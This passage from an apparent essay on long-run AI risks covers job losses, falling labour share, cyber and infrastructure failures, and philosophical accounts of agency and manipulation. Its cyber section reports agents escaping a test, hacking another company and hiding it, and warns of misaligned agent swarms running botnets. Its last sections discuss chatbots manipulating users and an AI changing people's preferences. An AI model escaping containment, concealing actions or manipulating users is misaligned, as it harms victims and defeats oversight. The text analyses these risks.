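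Statistics Canada's researchers have found even less reason to blame AI. In a November 2026 study, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, they found that firms had also cut youth hiring in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a common cause such as a slow economy. In an earlier paper for the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment had generally grown through December 2025, regardless of a job's exposure to AI. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, population changes or trade tensions with the United States. Youth unemployment in Canada also fell from 14.6% in September 2025 to 12.6% in July 2026, while AI systems were improving quickly (Business Data Lab, 2026).

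There could still be a smaller effect in Canada. A loss of 1% of jobs, concentrated among people in their early twenties, could easily go unnoticed in national totals. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting work in highly exposed occupations, while job separations stayed about equal. But it measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy and says AI is influencing who gets the jobs.

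AI probably explains part of the gap between young workers in exposed jobs and other workers, but nobody yet knows how much. A better test would compare otherwise similar firms that adopted AI at different times, but that is difficult because early adopters often differ in other ways that affect hiring.

### Workers' shrinking share of income

Between July and September 2026, employees' pay and benefits slipped to 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total that people, firms and governments earn from production in the country, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which employees received less than half of that income.

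Besides profit, the other half includes the earnings of the self-employed, rent, taxes on production and an allowance for wear on buildings and machines. AI could lower the employees' share by increasing that allowance, even if it replaced no workers, because AI servers lose their value within a few years and the loss counts towards gross income.

The decline also began long before generative AI. On a different measure, used by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that this is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. The share fell by 0.9 percentage points in that quarter alone, about twice the average annual fall since 2000. The decline may be speeding up, but a single quarter is weak evidence of that.

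In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that the productivity gains behind high profits largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to older automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. He also does not think 50% is a lower limit for workers' share if the gains keep going to owners of capital and a small number of firms. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) lists globalisation and weaker unions as causes alongside automation. The 49.6% figure therefore provides almost no evidence about how much AI has shifted income away from workers, although it confirms that income is moving in the direction the threat model predicts.

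### The case for permanent harm

The argument that economic disruption is the larger long-run threat depends on four premises: AI becomes able to do most of the work people are now paid to do, no comparable amount of new work appears for them, governments and other institutions fail to redistribute the gains in time, and the resulting poverty or exclusion doesn't correct itself.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for the first two in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He repeats his forecast that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He accepts that machines usually free people for other work, as they did when farm workers moved into factories, but thinks AI differs in speed and breadth.

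Speed matters because people need years to retrain. Amodei points out that in about two years AI models went from barely being able to complete a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. Breadth is the more worrying difference over the long run. A mechanical harvester couldn't do factory work, so people who lost farm jobs could take factory jobs. But entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law draw on similar mental abilities, and a system that can do one can probably soon do the others. In the model above, greater speed raises a, and greater breadth lowers q, the share of new tasks that go to people.

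Amodei adds that AI tends to master less demanding work first and then harder work. It may therefore displace less able people first, and retraining can't easily change ability. He fears this could create an underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people. He also doubts that people can rely for long on doing the work AI still does badly, because developers quickly find and fix its weaknesses.

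His view is worth hearing because he sees the newest systems early, but his company also benefits when people believe that AI will soon do their jobs. His forecast is specific enough to check by about 2030. A 19% shortfall among the youngest workers in exposed occupations is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

He gives less support to the premise about redistribution, since he proposes progressive taxation as one remedy and evidently thinks governments could still adopt it. The labour-share figures can't support it either, because they measure income before taxes and benefits. The best argument for it is that a company can replace a department in months, while parliaments can take years to agree on a new tax.

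Hardship normally pushes voters and unions to demand change. The premise that economic disruption won't correct itself is plausible only if those demands stop working, perhaps because firms and states no longer depend on people's labour.

### Past recoveries and slow-moving organisations

Optimists can point to earlier waves of technology, after which people stayed employed and real wages rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of human abilities. People could do many things that each new machine could not, and they moved to that work. Daco gives an example from the 1990s, when a handful of companies captured the early gains from computing before cheaper software spread through the economy and wages rose.

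Recovery can take decades, though. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British wages grew much more slowly than output per worker from about 1780 to 1840. That harm was temporary on a scale of centuries, but someone who entered a textile mill in 1790 could have worked a whole life without seeing much of the gain.

The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a different case for calm about the pace of change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to settle who is liable for its mistakes, rewrite its procedures and persuade its doctors to use it.

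A survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 fits this view well. Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with twenty or more employees used generative AI, but only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all these firms, had seen productivity gains. The most common main obstacle, cited by 38%, was a lack of uses for it. Genre and Parpais conclude that firms now find it harder to improve their organisation and performance with AI than to adopt it. The firms expect larger gains and moderate job losses over the next three years, so the delay may be short.

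Amodei agrees that adoption takes time but thinks this only postpones the problem, because new firms can organise around AI and take customers from older ones. If an established law firm needs fifteen years to reorganise, a rival that never hired junior lawyers might take its clients in five. New firms have less of an advantage where regulation applies to everyone, since a new hospital has to satisfy the same rules as an old one. The pace of disruption therefore depends largely on how many jobs are in industries that new firms can enter quickly.

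### If AI could do every job

Under full automation, AI and robots could do every task as well as people can and more cheaply, including tasks nobody has thought of yet. Displaced workers recovered in the past by moving to work that machines couldn't do. Full automation would leave no such work, so past recoveries would no longer be a reason to expect another.

Slow organisations would still delay the loss. In the model, with q at zero and new tasks still appearing at 2% a year, people's share of tasks halves about every six years if machines take over 10% of the tasks people do each year, and about every 17 years if they take over 2%. The extra decade could give governments time to write tax laws and build new ways of supporting people, but it wouldn't bring the jobs back.

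Kapoor and his co-authors don't expect AI to reach that point on all tasks soon. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If the gap lasts, people will keep a lot of open-ended work, and the case for permanent harm fails at its first premise. If it closes, an argument about the pace of change can't show that people will still have work once the change is complete.

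Economists have another reason to expect some human work to survive. Even if AI were better at everything, computing power would be limited, so its owners would use it for the most profitable tasks and leave others to people. But the wages for those remaining tasks might not cover rent. Amodei also thinks that if AI were thousands of times more productive than humans, even the small cost of dealing with a human worker might not be worth paying.

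People may also want other people to do certain jobs, such as nursing, teaching small children or playing football. Suppose labour's share of income fell from 60% to 10% because only this kind of work remained. If the economy had also grown to eight times its original size, workers' total income would still be a third higher than before.

If wages did collapse, full automation would generate enough income to compensate everyone. Suppose workers earn 60 units of a national income of 100, and automation then doubles national income to 200 but cuts wages to 20. A transfer of 40 units, or 20% of the new income, would leave workers as well off in money as before, and many governments already collect a larger share in tax. In a rich country that is home to the AI companies, the obstacle would be political. A poorer country that had relied on call centres and bookkeeping would be in a worse position,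 because it couldn't tax the foreign owners who had taken over the work.

### Probability, severity and persistence

Mild economic disruption, with fewer openings for beginners and some income moving from workers to owners, is more likely than not and may have started. A severe transition, with unemployment at the level of a deep recession for several years, is plausible if Amodei is right about speed, though the 2026 data don't show one beginning. Permanent harm is less likely because it needs all four premises. But the premises are related, so it would be a mistake to estimate the odds of each separately and multiply them. For example, a government that is too weak or unwilling to redistribute in the fifth year may well still be so in the fiftieth.

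The severity varies just as widely. The evidence so far concerns roughly 1% of jobs, and many of the people affected have probably found other work. Permanent poverty for most people in an economy with abundant goods would be among the worst outcomes short of mass death. With generous transfers, the remaining loss would be work itself, which some people would mourn and others would hardly miss.

Whether economic disruption is a great long-run threat depends on how long the harm lasts, and economic harm can be repaired faster than many other kinds. Lost income can be replaced quickly. In 2020, several governments were covering the wages of millions of idle workers within weeks of the first lockdowns. Lost training takes longer to replace, perhaps a generation, and Allen's figures suggest that wages can lag for sixty years even when machines leave people plenty of work. For the harm to last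 for centuries, AI would have to do nearly all work while people without wages remained unable to get a share of what it produced.

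## Disruption of technical systems: attack, cascading failure and repair

Governments can replace lost wages, but they can't restart a power station with money alone. How long a technical failure lasts depends on what broke and whether engineers still have what they need to fix it.

### How AI could bring down infrastructure

Attackers usually get in through a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something its designers meant to prevent. Some trick or pressure an employee instead. Finding a serious vulnerability could take a skilled person weeks. AI models search large programs much faster, and both attackers and defenders can use them. But defenders still have to fix a flaw once it's found. A hospital, for example, has to test the repair and choose an hour when it can safely restart its machines. Until then, anyone who knows about the flaw may be able to use it.

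AI agents also let a small group attack many targets at once. After an attack, a power company can normally borrow engineers and equipment from its neighbours, but not if they are under attack too. The damage from ten simultaneous attacks may therefore take much longer to repair than the damage from ten attacks spread over a year.

Shared software removes much of the safety that comes from having many separate operators. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of losing their payment systems on a given day. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten rely on a single component that has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that they fail together rises to 1%. Firms that use the same AI model to write their code or run their control rooms add a shared component of this kind.

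Automated systems can also trigger harmful reactions in each other. On 6 May 2010, a large automated sell order helped start a fall of nearly 1,000 points in the Dow Jones share index, most of which reversed within about half an hour. US regulators found that high-speed trading programs had passed the same futures contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 of them in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each program followed its own rules, and the trouble came from how they interacted, which no single firm could have tested.

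In a cascading failure, one part's failure puts extra strain on other parts, or takes away something they need, so that they fail too. When a power line shuts down, for example, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload and shut down in turn. Suppose each failure causes k further failures on average. If k is below 1, a single failure leads to this many in total, counting the first:

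1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 20 when k is 0.95, so a small increase in how tightly systems depend on each other can double the damage. Operators might notice no change until something breaks. If k is 1 or more, a cascade can keep growing until operators cut off the affected area or nothing connected to it is left to fail.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

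The largest recent failure of shared software was an accident, and it shows how quickly people can repair such a failure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update made the program try to read a twenty-first item from a list of twenty, and the computers crashed.

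CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already hit about 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres relied on them. Many of the machines could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to delete the faulty file from each one by hand.

The failure cascaded at Delta Air Lines, which had planes and crews but struggled to match them because its crew-tracking system could not catch up with the changes. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered within a few days. Delta put its loss at about $500 million. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

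CrowdStrike reported that over 97% of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 25 July, six days after the crash, and about 99% by 29 July. If technicians had repaired 97% of the damage after six days, the recovery rate was about 0.58 a day, or 213 a year, and half the damage was repaired in a little over a day. The hypothetical disruption in the earlier example has a recovery rate of 0.1 a year, which is about two thousand times slower.

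The real rate was probably lower than 213, because the 97% includes machines that never crashed, and because Delta's passengers were still stranded after its computers restarted. But even at a tenth of that rate, half the damage would have been repaired within two weeks. A bigger reservation is that CrowdStrike wanted to end the outage and could tell everyone what had caused it, while an attacker would try to hide the cause, destroy backups and strike again.

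### More vulnerabilities, and somewhat more attacks

People are finding software flaws at more than twice last year's rate. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

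If the share of published flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, doubling the number published also doubles the number exploited. Direct counts of exploited flaws show smaller increases. Cisco's security unit, Talos, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Google's researchers counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month between January and August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). VulnCheck recorded only 10% growth in exploited flaws between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, The Next Web reports.

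The 1.4% figure is also provisional. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so attackers may still exploit many of the flaws published this autumn. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, avoids dividing one count by the other because more organisations can now register vulnerabilities, which increases the number published without any change in what attackers do.

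Attackers don't seem to favour flaws found with AI. VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". But this sample can't include flaws that criminals find with AI and keep secret. Those would be more likely to appear among zero-days, the flaws attackers use before a fix exists. Google's count of exploited zero-days showed a moderate increase, from 8 a month to 11.

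Whether fixes keep up with newly found flaws depends on who maintains the software. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited one of the flaws in the October advisories. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, can find and fix hundreds of problems in one release cycle. Smaller projects often depend on a few volunteers, who may receive reports of flaws faster than they can fix them.

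Even after a maintainer releases a fix, every user has to install it. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that, with so many flaws to fix, security teams need to know which ones attackers are using and which of their own machines are exposed. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code. That is plausible for old code, but AI is also writing new code very quickly, and the number of undiscovered flaws will fall only if developers check the new code just as thoroughly before they release it.

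AI companies expect attacks to get worse. In an August 2026 letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other critical services had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Many of the companies behind the letter sell security products or the AI used in them, so they can profit from alarm. But they also see unreleased models that outsiders can't test, and they say in the letter that AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer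 (2026).

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. Banks, messaging services and software companies all rely on a few standard methods, so a weakness in one method could matter far more than a flaw in any single program.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier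 than they had intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

A replacement is therefore available before the damage has begun, which is unusual. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to post-quantum methods, unless AI breaks all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

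Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives some reason to take that exception seriously. It reports that the company's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack put no production system at risk. But if AI broke each replacement in turn, engineers would eventually have no secure scheme to move to. Two banks could still exchange secret keys by courier, but a shopper and a website that had never dealt with each other would have no easy way to do so.

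Changing encryption methods also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. Someone who recorded encrypted messages ten years ago could read them as soon as the old method failed, even if every system had switched by then.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

Amodei (2026) went much further than the companies' letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and that it would grow as AI became more powerful unless developers put guardrails in place.

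Amodei based the warning partly on an incident at OpenAI. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that about 700 of the company's agents got out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, while trying to complete the test, then tried to hide what they had done. The testers had deliberately removed safeguards to find the limits of what the agents could do. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe.

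Several security experts interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) doubted that claim. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to cost. An ordinary botnet is cheap to run, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power. Companies that sell access to models can cut attackers off, and attackers who run open models still have to pay for the computing.

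But a swarm could do enormous harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The CrowdStrike outage supports his claim, since it disabled less than 1% of Windows machines but grounded thousands of flights. The variety Dhamani describes makes a total takeover unlikely, but it does little to protect the software that everyone shares.

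Damage of $500 billion would be less than half a percent of the world's annual output. If it happened once, many firms would have a terrible year, but the long-run loss would be small. Persistence matters more than the sum, because if nobody could clear the botnet, the damage could recur every year.

### Why most damage heals

People usually notice technical failures at once. When card payments stop, shops, banks and customers all know about it. Each hour of the outage costs the operator money and brings politicians complaints, so nobody needs persuading that it should be fixed. Erosion of agency may produce no such complaints. Some technical attacks also go unnoticed, such as when an attacker quietly alters a bank's records for months.

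*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) lists "Systems Denial", the supposed inability of today's civilisation to function without internet-connected systems, among possible threats to civilisation. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, calls this risk debatable because people lived satisfactorily in 1995 without depending on a global internet. But he warns that the systems that supply food, water and energy are online without the kind of safeguards that protect nuclear weapons, and that attackers could cause "breakdowns of unplumbed depth".

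The fact that people lived well without the internet in 1995 does not show that they could go back to doing so next week. Shops and hospitals then had staff who used paper procedures every day, and a worker who was 35 at the time is now 66. Telephones drew power from the exchange, so they worked in a blackout. British telephone companies plan to retire the last of that network by the end of January 2027, and the digital lines that replace it fail in a power cut unless the customer has a battery. If AI systems balance the grid and dispatch ambulances reliably for thirty years, almost nobody will remember how to do either without them.

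That would make a failure more severe, but not necessarily longer. After an outage, people can repair the modern system or build a new one without going back to the systems of 1995, as long as they still have the tools and knowledge.

### When repair is slow or impossible

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017. After about 100 days, 55% of customers had electricity, and the last ones waited roughly eleven months. This is a recovery rate of about 2.9 per year, over seventy times slower than after the CrowdStrike crash but still about thirty times faster than in the invented example. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm and its aftermath had caused 2,975 excess deaths by the following February. The blackout caused only some of these deaths, but restoring power could not reverse them.

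Puerto Rico also had help from the mainland. An attack that blacked out a whole continent would leave fewer places able to send repair crews, and it might destroy equipment as well as software. Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and delivery can take two years or more. If an attack wrecked dozens of them, some regions might have to ration electricity for years.

Sometimes an attack also destroys what engineers need to repair the damage. In June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world. The shipping company Maersk, which Sotos gives as an example of systems denial, reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It managed this partly by luck. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the attack had wiped every copy of the records controlling access to Maersk's network except one in Ghana, on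 a machine that a power cut had already disconnected.

AI could create a similar weakness on a larger scale. If AI writes most of a grid's control software and engineers rely on an online AI service to understand it, an attack that cuts off the service also takes away their means of repair. Operators could greatly reduce this danger by keeping a capable model on a machine with no network connection and practising with it. A failure would last for decades only if nearly every country lost its equipment and expertise at about the same time.

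Repeated attacks are a more plausible way for the harm to last. If attacks of severity s happen N times a year and people recover from each at rate r, the average loss per year is:

N × s / r

Suppose there are six attacks a year, each initially removing a fifth of what people value, and half the damage is repaired within a week, so that r is about 36. The average loss is then about 0.033, equivalent to permanently losing about 3% of everything people value. Over fifty years it adds up to about 1.7, nearly three times the expected loss from the single invented disruption. The harm persists despite quick repairs because the attacks keep coming. This would continue only if attackers kept their advantage for decades and societies never disconnected or rebuilt the systems under attack. It is hard to believe that people would leave those systems unchanged while suffering an attack every two months.

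### How large is the threat over the long run?

Failures that disrupt millions of people for days are close to certain in the coming decades, since they already happen without AI. A national failure lasting weeks is plausible, and AI probably makes it more likely. The 2026 figures can't be used to estimate how much more likely, because they count flaws and exploits, and most exploits don't affect power grids. A worldwide failure lasting years is much less likely.

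A national blackout could be as severe as a war while it lasted. But if it took away half of what people in the country value, and the country recovered at Puerto Rico's rate, the total loss would be 0.5 / 2.9, or about 0.17 years, which is roughly two months of everything they value. Three or four such blackouts, each certain to happen, would be needed to match the invented disruption's expected loss of 0.6.

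Deaths could change that judgment more than slow repairs would. If a long blackout killed one person in a hundred, and each lost forty years of life, the loss would average 0.4 years per member of the original population, more than twice the loss from the outage itself. Puerto Rico's excess deaths were at a much lower rate, about one person in 1,100. So for the long run, it matters more whether hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries keep working during a failure than whether engineers take a week or a month to restore the last computer.

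## What agency is, and when influence becomes manipulation

Engineers can measure a blackout by counting the customers without power and the hours until it returns. But there is no agreed way to measure a loss of agency, partly because people can lose it in several ways.

Human agency has four parts: forming beliefs, forming aims, making choices, and having an effect on the world. A person can lose one and keep the others. Someone whose chatbot leaves out one side of a war may still vote freely, but on beliefs that someone else selected. A teenager may skillfully pursue followers after an app has made him want them more than friends. A man with firm opinions and clear aims may still let an AI assistant pick his job, his flat and his holidays. A voter may do all her own thinking and choosing in a country where officials follow an AI's recommendation whatever the election result. A ban on manipulative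 apps might help the teenager but wouldn't help the voter.

Avoiding AI wouldn't necessarily protect agency. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, uses "agency" for people's effectiveness in pursuing their ends and "autonomy" for whether their priorities are their own. He fears that people who refuse AI's help will become ineffective, especially when competing with those who accept it, and that those who accept it may end up with "autocomplete for life".

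### Options, competence and endorsement

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence (Davradou and Wood, 2000, *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*). To show why options matter, he imagined a man who has fallen into a pit. In the version in Wall's *Autonomy and Options*, nobody pushed or tricked him. His mind may work perfectly, but he can't lead his life on his own terms because he has nothing worthwhile to choose between, so bad luck can take away agency as thoroughly as a manipulator can.

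Extra options don't always help. Wall points out that some are so enticing that they draw people away from plans they care about, as the Sirens' song did to sailors. A companion chatbot that is always available and never bored might be such an option for a lonely student.

People also need the competence to use their options. A patient with five possible treatments has little agency if she can't understand any of them. An AI that explains them well gives her more agency, as long as she keeps trying to follow the explanations.

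Harry Frankfurt added a condition about motives. In his view, a person acts autonomously if, on reflection, they want to be moved by the desire that moves them. A smoker who wishes his craving had no power over him fails this test when he lights up. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning and hates it also fails, while someone who is glad to scroll that late passes.

However, whatever shaped a person's desire may also have shaped their reflection on it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives the example of a woman whose upbringing taught her that women should be subordinate to men, and who judges on reflection that her subordinate life is a good one. If she has to endorse that judgment too, she needs a further judgment, and so on without end. Frankfurt later suggested that it is enough for people to be satisfied with their motives, without "restlessness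 or resistance", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*. But an AI companion that soothed away every doubt would help its user meet that condition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that other philosophers look at how people came to have their values. This approach suits AI fairly well, since companies can record everything a system showed someone. But someone still has to decide which kinds of influence distort a person's values, and accounts of manipulation are roughly attempts to do that.

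### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, and from coercion, which forces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists tactics that many people would call manipulative, including charm, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt their own judgment. These tactics have no obvious feature in common.

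Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow. That definition would cover a subliminal advert that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such adverts worked, but it leaves out guilt trips, which work only because their targets think about them. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it then includes gruesome photographs on cigarette packets and smart clothes at a job interview.

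Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) instead defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. An app that detects when its users are lonely and times its offers accordingly fits this description well, but a daughter who nags her father for a new phone doesn't, since he knows what she is doing and why.

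A third account treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the proper standards, for example by making them feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous even though his wife is faithful. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this account the most influential but argues that it fails. In one counterexample, a boy's friends tell him truthfully that they will drop him unless he smokes. His belief is correct and his fear is reasonable, yet many people would say that his friends are manipulating him.

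That case fits the fourth account, which treats manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, and most philosophers who write about pressure consider it only one form of manipulation.

Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure in 2025 by arguing that both work by causing mistakes. Tricked people adopt a faulty belief or feeling, and pressured people give in against their own better judgment. But the nagged father might calmly conclude that buying a phone is better than another month of nagging. He would have made no obvious mistake, yet his daughter would arguably still have manipulated him. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition can work. He thinks cases resemble the clearest examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

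### Why researchers disagree about where persuasion ends

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a good reason. Fear of lung cancer seems a good reason to stop smoking, while fear of looking poor seems a bad reason to buy a watch. Sorting emotional appeals this way requires a view of what people have reason to want, so people who disagree about politics or religion will sort them differently. Philosophers also disagree about whose standards apply. A canvasser who scares people with a false story she sincerely believes isn't manipulating them by her own standards, but she may be by the standard of what is true.

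AI makes it more important to settle whether manipulation requires intent. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep its subscribers, and through trial and error the chatbot learns to tell people who want to leave that it will miss them, though nobody planned this. If manipulation requires intent, the chatbot isn't manipulating anyone. But Michael Klenk argues that people manipulate when they try to get others to do something and disregard whether they are showing them good reasons to do it. On that view, the chatbot's messages may well be manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of AI.

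In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) wanted a definition of manipulation that would help AI developers notice problems. They call an AI's communication manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the AI, judged by the AI's training objective, because the AI bypassed their reasoning, gave them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. The definition doesn't require intent. They admit that it is broad enough to cover some jokes and stories with plot twists, but they would rather flag harmless cases than miss harmful ones.

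A court that had to fine people for manipulation would want a narrower definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for law if it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. The definition also affects research, since two teams running experiments on AI persuasion could read the same conversations and report very different rates of manipulation if they defined it differently.

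### True arguments, welcome nudges and contented deference

Suppose an AI persuades a finance minister to abolish a banking rule with an argument that is ten thousand pages long and correct at every step. No one can check the argument. This is not clearly manipulation under any of the four accounts. The AI hides nothing, applies no pressure and gives her a true belief, and she sensibly trusts it because it has been right before.

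But a false argument of the same length might have convinced her just as well. Kenton and colleagues warn that a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth, so training a system to be convincing could also teach it to deceive. Patients trust doctors whose work they can't check, but other doctors and hospital death rates can expose a bad one. The minister needs a similar check, such as a rival AI that looks for errors, though this would help little if both systems had learned the same mistakes. Although the AI persuaded her fairly, without an independent check she has lost some control over what she believes.

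The second case is a nudge, which changes how people choose without taking away any options. Suppose an employer's AI system enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out, and a worker who never read the form is delighted to have it at 65. Her approval is some evidence that the nudge was acceptable, but people often come to like whatever they were given. The evidence would be stronger if she still approved after learning how the nudge worked, and if she would have regretted the opposite default. The pension probably passes both tests, since few people would be glad to reach 65 without one. An AI that nudged her towards one of two equally good careers might fail the second, because she could have ended up grateful for either.

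Koralus worries about the combined effect of many such nudges. If a few AI systems framed most decisions for millions of people, they could shape what a whole society wants, and fewer people would discover better ways of living by trying different things. He also cites evidence that nudges may have no effect once researchers correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If that is right, his worry depends on AI being much better at nudging than human officials have been, perhaps because it can tailor each nudge to one person.

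In the third case, a woman freely decides to follow an AI's advice on everything, and she is happy with the result. She passes Frankfurt's test, and nobody has manipulated her. Wall distinguishes living autonomously, which means continuing to make one's own decisions, from having once chosen a life in which someone else makes them. He thinks only the first has the value he associates with autonomy. He also describes a person who gets everything they would have chosen but has no control over whether they get it, and judges that something is missing. A very good AI adviser could put its user in that position.

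But monks also vow obedience, and it seems arrogant to tell them that they don't govern their own lives. Wall accepts that autonomous people can bind themselves, as they do when they marry, provided they keep enough options. The same test applies to the woman with the adviser. If she could cancel the service after ten years and manage on her own, she has kept her agency, even though she rarely uses it; otherwise she has lost it without anyone wronging her. Manipulation and loss of agency are therefore separate problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation under malicious use and risks to autonomy under systemic risks.

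### When an AI changes what people want

The remaining case is a system that changes people's preferences and then satisfies them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that telling an AI to give people what they want can have several conflicting meanings.

They represent what a person wants by a reward function, which scores each thing the AI does. The score depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If R<sub>θ</sub>(t) is the score that someone in state θ gives to what happens on day t, the total over T days is:

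R<sub>θ</sub>(1) + R<sub>θ</sub>(2) + … + R<sub>θ</sub>(T)

If θ never changes, the best policy is the one with the highest total score. But if the AI's actions can change θ, we have to choose which state of mind to score policies by before we can say which is best.

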